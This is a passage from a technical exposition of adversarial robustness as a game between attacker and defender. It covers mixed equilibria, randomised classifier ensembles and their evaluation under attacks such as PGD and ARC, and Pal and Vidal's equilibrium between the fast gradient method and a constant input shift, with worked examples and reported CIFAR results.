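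inf_μ max_Q L(μ, Q) = max_Q inf_μ L(μ, Q).

The attacker always has an optimal strategy, which is why the formula has "max" rather than "sup". The defender may have no optimal mixture, only a sequence of ever better ones. Even then, a δ-approximate equilibrium exists for every δ > 0. If the defender does have an optimal mixture, it forms an exact equilibrium with the attacker's optimal strategy.

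An optimal mixture always exists when the defender has finitely many classifiers, because the worst-case risk is a continuous function of their weights. For infinite sets, the conditions from Meunier and colleagues given earlier do not hold when a score of zero counts as an error. Counting errors this way guarantees that the attacker has an optimal strategy, but a defender with infinitely many classifiers may not have one.

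The theorem holds for any number of labels, so randomising also closes the gap in the triangle example. The defender doesn't need to randomise when there are two labels, no penalty for attacking and no restriction on the classifier, because Pydi and Jog's deterministic region already does as well as any mixture.

### Why the gap closes

The proof relies on the payoff being linear in each player's distribution. If either player follows one plan half the time and another plan the other half, the payoff is the average of the two plans' payoffs. Deterministic classifiers can't be averaged this way, because the threshold halfway between two others need not have the average of their risks.

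The other requirement is that the attacker's set of distributions is compact, so every sequence of attacks has a subsequence that approaches a permitted attack. The budget ensures this. If 99% of the original inputs lie in some bounded region, at least 99% of the moved inputs lie within ε of that region, so no probability can escape to infinity. Any limit of attacks within the budget is also within the budget. Attack maps alone don't form a compact set, because they can approach an even split without reaching it.

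A minimax theorem due to Ky Fan then gives the result. It requires only one player's strategy set to be compact, so the defender's set of classifiers can be as large and irregular as the set a neural network can represent.

Meunier and colleagues state their theorem for attacks without a penalty, but their argument also works with Pinot and colleagues' penalties. The attacker chooses a coupling, as in the definition of W∞. Both penalties are averages over the coupling, so the payoff remains linear. A limit of couplings never has a higher penalty than the couplings approaching it, so the payoff also remains upper semicontinuous. The penalised game therefore has approximate mixed equilibria even where Theorem 1 rules out a pure one. Pinot and colleagues left this question open in 2020.

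### Mixing in a second classifier

What Pinot and colleagues did prove is that a mixture can beat a given deterministic classifier. In their Theorem 2, the defender starts with any classifier h₁, finds an optimal attack on it, and then finds a best response h₂ to that attack. Under the mass penalty, the defender uses h₁ with probability α and h₂ otherwise. For every α with

max(λ, 1 − λ) < α < 1,

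the mixture has a lower penalised worst-case risk than h₁ alone. They consider only deterministic attack maps, which costs an attacker who moves second nothing.

The proof uses a simpler h₂ than the full best response. This h₂ gives the same labels as h₁ except in the attackable band on the positive side, which it labels −1. For the bell curves with h₁'s threshold at 0, this puts h₂'s threshold at 0.5. The attacker's best payoff then changes only for inputs where the two classifiers disagree, or from which the attacker can reach a point where they disagree.

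| Where the input starts | True label | Payoff against h₁ | Payoff against the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive-side band (0 to 0.5) | +1 | 1 − λ | 1 − λ |
| Positive-side band (0 to 0.5) | −1 | 1 | α |
| Just beyond that band (0.5 to 1) | +1 | 0 | 0 |
| Just beyond that band (0.5 to 1) | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative-side band (−0.5 to 0) | +1 | 1 | 1 |
| Negative-side band (−0.5 to 0) | −1 | 1 − λ | α − λ |

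The defender gains on the negative inputs in both bands. Those in the positive-side band were always misclassified before, but h₂ labels them correctly. The attacker could push some of them farther right, where both classifiers fail, but this would give the attacker only 1 − λ, which is less than α. The attacker can still push negative inputs from the other band across 0, but h₂ labels them correctly there, so the attack succeeds only with probability α.

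Mixing could backfire on the positive inputs. Those between 0.5 and 1 were safe from an attack on h₁, but the attacker can now push them into the band, where h₂ misclassifies them. This succeeds with probability 1 − α and carries a penalty of λ, so it isn't worth doing when α is above 1 − λ. For positive inputs already in the band, the attacker's best move is still to push them below 0, where both classifiers get them wrong. That gives the attacker 1 − λ, which is more than the 1 − α from leaving them alone, because α is above λ.

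The defender's total gain is therefore

(1 − α) × (share of all inputs that are negative and start in either band).

As in Theorem 1, the gain is positive only if the band exists and contains inputs of the opposite class. In the earlier example, where 90% of inputs were positive and position revealed nothing about the label, no mixture can beat the constant classifier.

### How much can the defender gain?

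The weight on h₂ must stay below λ, so the guaranteed gain shrinks to zero as λ does, and at λ = 0 no weight is permitted. For the bell curves, negative inputs in the two bands make up 12.1% of all inputs. With λ = 0.1, the gain is below about 0.012, compared with the attacker's payoff of 0.294 against h₁ alone, and with λ = 0.01 the gain is below about 0.0012.

The full best response does slightly worse here than the simple h₂. If the attacker moves inputs by the full budget, the best response is the striped classifier, which, like h₁, has a score of zero at 0. The attacker can fool both classifiers by moving inputs from both bands to exactly 0, which keeps the gain below 0.009.

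Adding a third classifier doubles the gain. Suppose the defender uses thresholds at −0.5, 0 and 0.5 with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Randomising now helps as much on the positive inputs in the two bands as on the negative ones. By direct calculation, the attacker's best payoff is 0.269, so the defender gains 0.024 over the single threshold.

No mixture can do much better than this if λ is small. Randomising can't reduce the attacker's payoff below what the attacker can guarantee by moving first. The defender therefore gains at most the duality gap, which the earlier bound limits to 0.085 when λ is 0.1.

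The norm penalty limits the gain from randomising even more. Pinot and colleagues let h₂ relabel only the part of the band that is at least a distance δ from the inputs that were out of reach. An attacker who pushes one of those inputs into the relabelled part then incurs a penalty of at least λδ, so the weight on h₂ must stay below λδ. In the bell-curve example with λ = 0.1, this keeps the guaranteed gain below 0.004.

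A similar benefit appears in strategic classification, where people change their own data to obtain a favourable decision, such as a loan. *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025) identifies conditions under which the best randomised classifier outperforms the best deterministic one. It also finds that reliably fitting a randomised classifier takes a similar amount of data to fitting a deterministic one, but notes that existing regulations may limit the use of randomised classifiers in some areas.

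### The two-network defence of 2020

Pinot and colleagues turned Theorem 2 into a training method called boosted adversarial training. They first trained a network adversarially, then attacked it and trained a second network in the ordinary way on the resulting examples. For each input, the defence used the first network with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. They found these probabilities by trial. All the networks were 28-layer image classifiers of the same design.

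An attack that ignores randomisation can make a random defence look stronger than it is, so they adapted two standard attacks to the mixture. The adapted attacks compute the average using the exact weights of the two networks instead of estimating it by sampling. The table gives the share of images classified correctly. Perturbations are limited to 0.031 per coordinate for projected gradient descent (PGD) and to 0.8 in Euclidean length for Carlini and Wagner's attack. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 categories instead of ten.

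| Data and defence | Unaltered images | Adaptive PGD | Adaptive Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one adversarially trained network | 0.83 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10, mixture | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| CIFAR-100, one adversarially trained network | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-100, mixture | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.38 |

Part of the improvement from 0.42 to 0.55 came from the choice of the first network. The single network, which scored 0.42, was the one that did best on unaltered images. The mixture started from a network selected for its accuracy under attack, which scored 0.46 on its own. When Pinot and colleagues built a mixture on the 0.42 network instead, it reached 0.52.

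They also wrote that Theorem 2 ensures that the mixture does at least as well as its first network. But the theorem doesn't apply to this experiment. The attacks in the test carried no penalty within the budget, and a weight of 0.8 on the first classifier would require λ above 0.2. The theorem also assumes that the second classifier does exactly what the defender wants in the band, which a trained network may not do.

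### An attack suited to mixtures

Two years later, *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2022) showed that the adaptive version of PGD was the problem. This attack follows the gradient of the average loss. For linear classifiers, that amounts to attacking a single averaged classifier that may not belong to the mixture.

PGD can fail against a randomised defender because it follows the average gradient. Suppose the defender tosses a coin to choose between two linear classifiers, and the attacker must move an input more than 0.9 to the right to fool one or more than 0.9 upwards to fool the other. With a budget of 1, the attacker can fool either one and so succeed half the time. But the average gradient points diagonally, so PGD moves the input only 0.71 in each direction and fools neither.

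Dbouk and Shanbhag's own attack, ARC ("attacking randomized ensembles of classifiers"), deals with one classifier at a time. It starts with the one the defender is most likely to use and finds the smallest perturbation that fools it. For each further classifier, it adjusts the current perturbation to fool that one too, rescales the result to fit the size limit, and keeps it only if the mixture's expected accuracy doesn't rise. For neural networks, it approximates each network with a linear one near the current point and repeats the process.

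When every linear classifier in the mixture labels an input correctly, ARC provably finds a successful perturbation if one exists, though not necessarily the most damaging one. Adaptive PGD has no such guarantee.

They tested the 2020 defence by retraining it on CIFAR-10 with five network designs. They chose the weights by the original procedure, which put about 0.9 on the first network. The accuracies below are percentages for a perturbation budget of 8/255 per coordinate.

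| Network design | Single adversarially trained network, PGD | Mixture, adaptive PGD | Mixture, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 45.7 | 61.1 | 40.7 |
| MobileNetV1 | 49.2 | 59.3 | 44.6 |
| VGG-16 | 49.0 | 57.8 | 42.9 |
| ResNet-18 | 51.7 | 61.6 | 47.4 |
| WideResNet-28-4 | 51.9 | 63.9 | 48.7 |

With every design, the mixture looked better than the single network under adaptive PGD and worse under ARC. The same reversal occurred with Euclidean budgets and on three other image datasets (house numbers, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet). Giving PGD more attempts did not expose the weakness. With ten random starts instead of one, the attack reaches an average loss at least as high, yet the ResNet-20 mixture's measured accuracy rose slightly, from 62.80% to 62.95%.

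The table exaggerates the mixtures' disadvantage because the single networks faced PGD and the mixtures faced ARC. In their 2023 paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag tested single networks with a slightly modified ARC and measured accuracies of 42.0% for ResNet-20, 46.2% for MobileNetV1 and 48.7% for ResNet-18. Compared with these figures, the mixtures are 1.3 to 1.6 points less accurate, instead of 4 to 5, although the two papers may not have used the same trained networks. In their 2022 paper, Dbouk and Shanbhag made a more direct comparison by varying the weight a mixture gave each network and attacking each version with ARC. The mixture was always most accurate when the first network had all the weight, so that there was no mixing.

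A separate test supports the same conclusion. *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* reports CIFAR-10 results for two attacks that differ in the loss they try to increase. The 2020 method's mixture scored 53.3% against the attack using the loss from that method's training, while a single adversarially trained network scored 49.7%. Against the other attack, the mixture scored 45.2% and the single network 48.1%. When the attacker could use whichever attack worked better on each image, the scores fell to 45.0% and 47.6%, respectively.

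### What mixtures can and cannot gain

Simple arithmetic could have raised doubts about the original 0.55. Dbouk and Shanbhag observe that the method leaves the second network with no robustness of its own, so that an attacker can fool it on every image. The first network scored 0.46, so the attacker could fool it on at least 54% of images. An attacker who targets the first network on those images succeeds at least 80% of the time, and one who targets the second network on the rest succeeds at least 20% of the time. The error rate is then at least

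0.8 × 0.54 + 0.2 × 0.46 = 0.524,

which limits the mixture's accuracy to 0.476. Equal weights would raise the limit only to 0.50.

Dbouk and Shanbhag's 2023 paper gives a general bound. Let η₁ ≤ η₂ ≤ … ≤ η_M be the worst-case risks of M classifiers, from the most robust to the least. Every mixture of them has a worst-case risk η with

min_k (η_k / k) ≤ η ≤ η_M.

The upper bound means that a mixture is never worse than its worst member. Ensembles that average their members' scores have no such guarantee, even if every member is robust. The lower bound comes from an attacker who targets one classifier at a time. If the defender draws from k equally robust classifiers with equal probability, the attacker can pick one and fool it whenever the defender draws it, so the risk is at least η_k / k. Tighter bounds are not possible from the individual risks alone.

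Mixing two classifiers can't help if one has more than twice the risk of the other. Adding a network that the attacker can always fool can therefore help only if the attacker can fool the other network at least half the time. The earlier formula for pairs also implies that a split of 0.9 to 0.1 is never the only optimal choice, because either equal weights or a single classifier does at least as well. With three classifiers, the defender needs to check only ten sets of weights, including (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (1/2, 1/4, 1/4).

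These results suggest training the later networks to be robust too. Dbouk and Shanbhag's 2023 method attacks the whole mixture, including the network being trained, and trains that network on the resulting examples. Under the ARC attack, mixtures trained this way were more accurate than a single adversarially trained network, as follows.

| Network design | Networks in mixture | CIFAR-10, single | CIFAR-10, mixture | CIFAR-100, single | CIFAR-100, mixture |
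|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 5 | 42.0 | 47.4 | 17.7 | 21.1 |
| MobileNetV1 | 5 | 46.2 | 49.9 | 23.5 | 27.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 4 | 48.7 | 52.1 | 24.2 | 26.9 |

The gains are modest, at about 3 to 5 points. For five ResNet-20 networks, the lower bound alone would allow an accuracy of up to 88% on CIFAR-10, although this mixture gets only 76% of unaltered images right. Much of the gain doesn't depend on the special training method, since five ResNet-20 networks that Dbouk and Shanbhag trained adversarially but independently of one another reached 45.8% as a mixture.

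The main practical benefit of randomising may be that it requires less computation. A deterministic ensemble that averages the scores of four ResNet-20 networks reached 46.3% on CIFAR-10, almost the same as the 46.4% of a four-network mixture, but it has to run all four networks on every input, while the mixture runs only one. Dbouk and Shanbhag also note that training a single larger network can match the deterministic ensemble's robustness with the same amount of computation.

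Methods that aim directly at a mixed equilibrium have produced gains of similar size or smaller. Meunier and colleagues alternate between updating the networks and updating their weights in the mixture, and reported an improvement of just over 1 percentage point on CIFAR-10. Training two networks this way took about four times as long as ordinary adversarial training, and training four took about twelve times as long. In the comparison from *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game*, their method scored 47.3% with two, three or four networks, slightly below the 47.6% for a single network. That paper's own method reached 49.4% with four networks. An idealised version of it, with continuous updates instead of discrete steps, provably converges to a mixed equilibrium.

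### Voting and noise

Mixtures help only if the networks fail in different ways even when the attacker knows all of them. Testing each network on attacks made for the others doesn't establish that they do. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) examined three networks trained to have different weaknesses, each of which resisted about 87% of the attacks made for the others. Drawing one of the three at random gave 43.4% accuracy under adaptive PGD but 14.9% under ARC.

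*The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) studies a majority vote among different models that perform about equally well. If the models fail almost independently on an altered input, the probability that the vote fails decreases exponentially with the number of models. But the attack in this argument targets one model rather than the vote. Pinot and colleagues noted in 2020 that attacks designed for voting ensembles had broken every earlier voting ensemble they reviewed.

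Randomising has a further drawback when the attacker can submit the same altered input several times. Each attempt gets a new draw, so an attack that succeeds half the time has a 7/8 chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts. Another reason to avoid random answers, given in *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024), is that in critical decisions the same input should always receive the same label. For classifiers that add random noise to their input, the paper proposes drawing several noise samples in advance, fixing them, and taking a majority vote over the resulting labels. The new classifier is deterministic and retains the performance of the random one.

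Noise can also provide a kind of guarantee that Pinot and colleagues said their mixture lacked, one that doesn't depend on finding the best attack. *CEAR* (2026) applies randomised smoothing to ensembles. It runs the ensemble on many noisy copies of an input to estimate which label it is most likely to give. If that label's probability is above one half with high confidence, the method returns the label and a Euclidean distance within which no perturbation can change it. Otherwise, it gives no answer. The smoothed classifier is deterministic because each input has a fixed most probable label under noise, and the random samples only estimate that label.

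## Why do a gradient attack and a constant shift form an equilibrium near a flat boundary?

In every game so far, the defender has chosen a classifier or a mixture of several. Pal and Vidal's defender is given a trained classifier and can only adjust its inputs. The attacker adds a perturbation to each input, the defender adds a correction, and the classifier labels the sum. This game has a pure equilibrium, and the proof is short.

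### Two players who change the same input

The classifier labels each point x as sgn f(x), where f is its score function. Pal and Vidal assume these labels are correct, so the classifier makes no errors until someone changes an input. In the bell-curve example, even the best classifier erred on 16% of inputs.

The attacker chooses a function a that gives each input x its own perturbation a(x). This is an attack map in different notation, since x moves to x + a(x), and perturbing carries no penalty. The defender chooses a single vector v and adds it to every input. Neither a(x) nor v may be longer than ε in Euclidean length. The classifier then receives

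x + a(x) + v.

The players choose at the same time. For each input, the attacker gets +1 if the label has changed and −1 if it hasn't, and the defender gets the opposite.

To decide whether the label has changed, Pal and Vidal replace f with its linear approximation at x,

f_L(x′) = f(x) + ∇f(x)·(x′ − x).

The gradient ∇f(x) points in the direction that raises the score fastest. The approximation's boundary is flat and perpendicular to the gradient. Pal and Vidal consider the approximation accurate if no input lies within 2ε of a curved part of the real boundary, because the two players together can move an input by up to 2ε.

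### Which shifts protect an input?

The robust set R(x) contains the defender's shifts that keep the label of x unchanged whatever the attacker adds. (It has nothing to do with the risk R(h).) For an input with a positive label, the score after both moves is

f(x) + ∇f(x)·v + ∇f(x)·a(x).

The attacker wants to make this negative. With a perturbation of length ε, the most the attacker can take off the score is ε‖∇f(x)‖, by pushing directly against the gradient. The label therefore survives every attack exactly when f(x) + ∇f(x)·v is at least ε‖∇f(x)‖. For a negative label the signs are reversed, and one formula covers both cases:

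R(x) = { v : ‖v‖ ≤ ε and sgn(f(x)) · (f(x) + ∇f(x)·v) ≥ ε‖∇f(x)‖ }.

The "≥" means an input that lands exactly on the boundary keeps its label. Pinot and colleagues counted such an input as an error.

The formula is easier to picture in terms of distance. Let d = |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖, which is the distance from x to the flat boundary, and let n be the vector of length 1 that points from the boundary towards x. Dividing the condition by ‖∇f(x)‖ gives

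n·v ≥ ε − d.

The shift must move the input at least ε − d farther from the boundary, so that the attacker's full step cannot bring it across. The shifts that do this form a half-space, and R(x) is the part of that half-space inside the ball of radius ε.

| Distance d from the boundary | Robust set |
|---|---|
| 2ε or more | Every permitted shift |
| Between ε and 2ε | More than half of the ball, including no shift at all |
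| Exactly ε | Half of the ball |
| Between 0 and ε | A cap smaller than half of the ball, which excludes the zero shift |

Every robust set contains the shift of length ε that points directly away from the boundary, so any single input is easy to protect. But the defender must apply the same shift to all inputs, and inputs on different sides of the boundary need shifts in different directions. Two inputs on opposite sides of the same flat boundary share a protective shift only if their distances from the boundary add up to at least 2ε.

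### An attack that suits every defence

The fast gradient method (FGM) takes one step of length ε towards the boundary:

a_FGM(x) = −ε sgn(f(x)) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖.

Pal and Vidal prove that FGM is a best response to every defence in their game. In the score after both moves, the attacker's contribution ∇f(x)·a(x) and the defender's contribution ∇f(x)·v are separate terms, so the attacker can't affect the defender's term. For a positive input, the attacker's term can't be lower than −ε‖∇f(x)‖, and FGM reaches that value. So if any permitted perturbation changes the label after the shift v, FGM changes it too.

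This holds for every v, so it also holds on average when the defender draws v at random. The attacker doesn't need to know which shift the defender has chosen, which makes the attack a dominant strategy.

The published proof reaches the same conclusion geometrically. If some perturbation carries the shifted input across the boundary, rotating that perturbation until it meets the boundary at a right angle keeps the input on the far side. (Readers who follow the proof should know that one line has the attacker's payoffs of +1 and −1 the wrong way round. The next line is correct.)

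A reviewer of Pal and Vidal's paper found the optimality of FGM unsurprising, because FGM was designed as the best attack on a linear function. That is true when there is no defence, and the equilibrium result adds that a constant shift by the defender doesn't change the best attack. The same argument holds if the shift varies with the original input x, but it fails if the shift depends on the perturbed input x + a(x), because the attacker can then influence the shift.

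### The defender's best shift

Since the attacker will use FGM whatever happens, the defender only has to find the best reply to it. Against FGM, a shift v preserves the label of x exactly when v belongs to R(x). The share of the data for which this is true is the coverage,

c(v) = P(v ∈ R(X)),

which Pal and Vidal write as φ(v). The attacker gets −1 on this share of the data and +1 on the rest, for a total of 1 − 2c(v). The defender therefore wants a shift v* with the highest possible coverage. One exists because every robust set includes its own edge. If a sequence of shifts approaches v, then v protects every input that infinitely many of them protect, so coverage can't suddenly drop in the limit.

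FGM and v* form a pure Nash equilibrium. Writing u(a, v) for the attacker's average payoff, we have

u(a, v*) ≤ u(a_FGM, v*) = 1 − 2c(v*) ≤ u(a_FGM, v)

for every attack a and every shift v. The first inequality holds because FGM is a best response to every shift, and the last because no shift has higher coverage than v*. In terms of adversarial risk, the attacker changes the label of a share 1 − c(v*) of the inputs.

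Pal and Vidal call the outcome "winner takes all" in two extreme cases. If c(v*) = 1, the defender protects every input, and if c(v*) = 0, the attacker succeeds on every input. The second case can hardly occur in their model. Every input off the boundary has a robust set of positive volume, so a shift drawn at random from the ball has some chance of protecting it. Some shift must therefore protect a positive share of the data, unless practically all inputs lie exactly on the boundary. The attacker can still succeed on nearly every input if the inputs lie very near many pieces of boundary that face different directions.

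When f is linear, the whole boundary is flat, and the defender can always protect at least half the data. A shift of length ε in the direction of the gradient protects every positive input, and the opposite shift protects every negative one, so the defender can choose the shift that protects the more common label. This guarantee is weak, though, because a classifier that always predicted the more common label would do as well.

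v* is hard to compute in high dimensions. Given n sample inputs, the defender looks for a point in the ball that lies in as many of n half-spaces as possible, and another reviewer noted that such problems are NP-hard in general. Pal and Vidal approximate the solution with gradient steps and test this method on small image classifiers.

### Five inputs on a line

Let f(x) = x, so the boundary is at 0, and let the budget be 0.5. The data consist of five equally likely inputs at 0.3, 0.4, 0.8, −0.2 and −0.9. FGM moves the positive inputs 0.5 to the left and the negative ones 0.5 to the right.

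| Input | Label | Shifts that protect it | Position after FGM | Position after FGM and a shift of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +1 | 0.2 to 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | +1 | 0.1 to 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | +1 | −0.3 to 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| −0.2 | −1 | −0.5 to −0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| −0.9 | −1 | −0.5 to 0.4 | −0.4 | −0.1 |

Without a shift, only the inputs at 0.8 and −0.9 are safe, so coverage is 2/5 and the attacker's payoff is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. A shift of 0.3 protects every input except −0.2, which raises coverage to 4/5 and lowers the attacker's payoff to −0.6. No shift protects all five, because the input at −0.2 is safe only if the shift is −0.3 or lower, and the input at 0.3 is safe only if it is at least 0.2.

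The shift moves the input at −0.2 to 0.1, where the classifier gets it wrong even without an attack. The defender accepts this error in exchange for classifying the other four inputs correctly whatever the attacker does.

For a single boundary at 0, a shift v leaves inputs between −v − ε and −v + ε unprotected. This window is always 2ε wide, and the defender can slide it by up to ε in either direction. The best shift puts the window where the data are sparsest. With no shift, the window runs from −0.5 to 0.5 and contains three of the five inputs. With a shift of 0.3, it runs from −0.8 to 0.2 and contains only one.

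### "Randomized smoothing" without a Gaussian

Pal and Vidal call the defence in their theorem randomized smoothing. It draws a shift uniformly from the set V* of all shifts with the highest coverage. In the five-input example, V* runs from 0.2 to 0.4.

The name usually refers to a different method, which takes the most common label under Gaussian noise. Pal and Vidal say in a footnote that their defence doesn't sample from a Gaussian, but a reviewer still called the name misleading. Later papers show this confusion. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) uses the name for both methods. *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes them but describes the equilibrium defence as a uniform draw from all permitted shifts.

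These differences matter even in the small example:

- A shift drawn from V* protects 80% of the inputs.
- A shift drawn uniformly from the whole range between −0.5 and 0.5 protects 52% on average.
- Gaussian smoothing protects 40%, the same as no defence. The noise is as likely to raise the score as to lower it, so with a flat boundary the most common label is always the one that the classifier would have given without noise.

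In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues noticed a related weakness when they trained networks on noisy images. Noise that averages to zero does not change a linear score on average. Their network trained without noise misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples, compared with 86.2% for one trained with random changes of +ε or −ε to each pixel and 90.4% for one trained with uniform noise.

The defender also doesn't need to randomise. If the defender mixes several shifts, the coverage of the mixture is the average of their coverages, which can't exceed c(v*). Pal and Vidal state their theorem for a random defence, but they note that a defender who always uses the same member of V* does just as well, so the result also holds for pure strategies.

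The defender should use one of the best shifts, though, not the average of several. Suppose the inputs come from the two bell curves in equal proportions, the budget is again 0.5, and the classifier f(x) = x defines the labels. The data are densest around 0, so the defender wants to slide the window as far from 0 as possible. The best shifts are 0.5 and −0.5, each of which protects 76.1% of the inputs. Their average is no shift, which protects 75.8%.

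### Budgets for each coordinate

Pal and Vidal prove their theorem for Euclidean budgets. Image researchers more often limit the change to each coordinate, the setting for which Goodfellow and colleagues designed FGSM. The equilibrium still holds in that setting, but the rotation argument fails because the permitted perturbations form a box, and the most damaging one usually points to a corner of the box rather than directly at the boundary.

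What the proof needs instead is the lowest value that ∇f(x)·a can take within the budget. Write g for the gradient and gᵢ for its coordinates. If no coordinate of a is larger than ε, then

g·a = Σ gᵢaᵢ ≥ −ε Σ |gᵢ| = −ε‖g‖₁,

where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. The two sides are equal when each aᵢ is −ε times the sign of gᵢ. For a positive input this is exactly the FGSM step, and for a negative input the signs are reversed. Training losses for two labels generally fall as the score moves towards the correct side, so following the gradient of the loss, as FGSM does, leads to the same step.

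The quantity ‖g‖₁ is the dual norm of g for the per-coordinate budget. In general, the dual norm of g is the largest value of g·a over all vectors a of length at most 1, with length measured as it is for the budget. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) derives FGSM this way from Hölder's inequality, and Dobriban and colleagues use the same identity for linear classifiers. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) gives an explicit formula for the best perturbation under a family of budgets. For a positive input with gradient (3, 4), three of these budgets, each of size 0.1, give the following attacks.

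| What the budget limits | Best perturbation | Fall in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean length | (−0.06, −0.08) | 0.5 |
| Change to each coordinate | (−0.1, −0.1) | 0.7 |
| Sum of the changes to all coordinates | (0, −0.1) | 0.4 |

With any of these budgets, the attacker's and the defender's contributions to the score are still separate, so the best attack doesn't depend on the shift. The robust set keeps its form, with the dual norm in place of ‖∇f(x)‖:

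R(x) = { v : ‖v‖ ≤ ε and sgn(f(x)) · (f(x) + ∇f(x)·v) ≥ ε‖∇f(x)‖_dual }.

The defender again maximises coverage. For per-coordinate budgets, FGSM and the shift with the highest coverage therefore form a pure equilibrium.

No approximation is involved when the classifier is linear. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. It misclassified 1.6% of unaltered digits and 99% of those that FGSM had perturbed with a budget of 0.25, and no attack with that budget could have caused more errors. A constant shift in favour of one digit could have held the error rate under attack to about one half, but the classifier would then have labelled nearly everything a 3, or nearly everything a 7.

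### A defender who can react to the input

The restriction to one shift for all inputs is the most disputed part of the game. Pal and Vidal justify it on the grounds that existing defences often treat every input the same way, and that a real defender receives only the perturbed input, not the original or its label. One reviewer objected that median filters and other denoising methods make corrections that depend on the image. Another argued that a defender who doesn't know the label can still consider where the input lies relative to the boundary. Wu and colleagues also call the restriction too strict.

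Some restriction is necessary, because a defender who knew the original input would always win. Such a defender could shift each input by ε directly away from the boundary, which would cancel FGM and protect against every other attack, so coverage would be 1. For example, the input at −0.2 would get a shift of −0.5. The problem would also be trivial, because the defender could read off the correct label from the original input.

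A more realistic defender sees the perturbed input z = x + a(x) and chooses a correction that depends on z. This freedom doesn't help in the five-input example. FGM moves both 0.8 and −0.2 to 0.3, and no rule based only on the position 0.3 can label both correctly. Every such defence therefore mislabels at least one of the five inputs, and the constant shift of 0.3 mislabels exactly one. Wu and colleagues make the same point about inputs close to a boundary, where an input at ε/2 may be an unaltered positive one or a negative one that started at −ε/2.

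A small change to the data makes FGM fail against such a defender. If the input at −0.2 is at −0.1 instead, FGM sends the five inputs to five different places, so a defender who reacts to the position can return each one to its own side and make no errors. The attacker does better to move the inputs at 0.3 and −0.1 to the same point, such as 0.1, which again guarantees one error in five. This attack and the constant shift of 0.3 form a pure equilibrium, even if the defender may react to the input.

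When the boundary has several pieces, a constant shift can be a worse defence than one that depends on the received input. Suppose f(x) = 3 − |x|, so the classifier outputs +1 between −3 and 3, and the budget is again 0.5. Two positive inputs are at −2.8 and 2.8, and two negative inputs are at −5 and 5. The input at −2.8 must be shifted right and the one at 2.8 must be shifted left, so a constant shift protects at most three of the four. A defender who moves every received input 0.5 towards zero protects all four against any attack.

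This second defender in effect moves the boundaries from −3 and 3 to −3.5 and 3.5. Choosing corrections that depend on the received input amounts to choosing a new classifier, though its labels can differ from the old ones only within ε of the old boundary. Allowing such corrections would make Pal and Vidal's game much closer to the one that Pinot and colleagues study.

Wu and colleagues built a defence of this kind, called Hedge Defense. It takes 20 gradient steps from the received image, each raising the total loss over all possible labels. In adversarially trained networks, the loss for the true label tends to change more slowly than the others, so these steps tend to raise the losses for the wrong labels more. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255 per coordinate, they reported that the defence raised one network's accuracy from 66.16% to 72.66% against AutoAttack, a standard set of four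 attacks, which did not account for the defence. On a second network, an attack that did account for it lowered the defended accuracy only slightly, from 66.38% to 65.78%. That network's accuracy without the defence was 63.17%.

Stronger attacks removed the gain. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) reports 61.0% accuracy with Hedge Defense and 63.0% for the same network without it. Hedge Defense also made labelling an image take 46 times as long. Of the nine defences tested that adapt to the received input, none significantly improved on a good fixed network, and four made the underlying network less robust. *Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024), which proposes another defence of this type, also found that Hedge Defense lowered worst-case accuracy. The striped classifier for the two bell curves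 failed in the same way.

### Why play settles instead of going round in circles

If the players in Pal and Vidal's game take turns responding, the attacker plays FGM, the defender chooses v*, and play stops because the attacker has no reason to change. But in the game with a penalty, the attacker has to aim again whenever the defender relabels the band.

A constant shift moves a flat boundary parallel to itself, so the attacker can keep perturbing inputs in the same direction towards it. For example, adding 0.3 to every input has the same effect as moving the threshold from 0 to −0.3. This is Gnecco Heredia and colleagues' case of parallel boundaries, where the matching penny gap is zero at every input.

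The equilibrium also depends on the attacker incurring no penalty for moving inputs. In the five-input example, suppose there is a small penalty for each input moved. Against the shift of 0.3, the attacker moves nothing, since four inputs are out of reach and the classifier already gets the fifth wrong. The defender then does better without a shift, because all five unmoved inputs get the right label. The attacker responds by pushing the inputs at 0.3, 0.4 and −0.2 across the boundary, and the defender goes back to a shift of 0.3. Checking the other shifts in the same way shows that no pure equilibrium is left. Holding the classifier fixed is therefore not enough to prevent the cycle that Pinot and colleagues describe.

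The boundary must also be flat, and for the linear approximation to be safe, each input must have at most one flat piece of boundary within 2ε. Suppose the classifier outputs +1 only between −0.4 and 0.4, the budget is 0.5, and the only input is at 0. If the defender shifts the input right by 0.2, the attacker must push it right, because a push to the left would leave it inside the strip at −0.3. If the defender shifts it left, the attacker must push left. The attacker can defeat any single shift, but a defender who tosses a coin between 0.2 and −0.2 saves the input half the time. This is matching pennies again, so there is no pure equilibrium. Both edges of the strip are flat, so Pal and Vidal's condition about curved parts of the boundary doesn't exclude this example. A reviewer raised the same problem of parallel boundaries less than 2ε apart.

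## Does the locally linear equilibrium hold for trained networks?

The equilibrium between FGM and a constant shift is guaranteed for a trained network only if no input lies within 2ε of a bend in the boundary. Pal and Vidal give two reasons to think trained networks roughly meet this condition.

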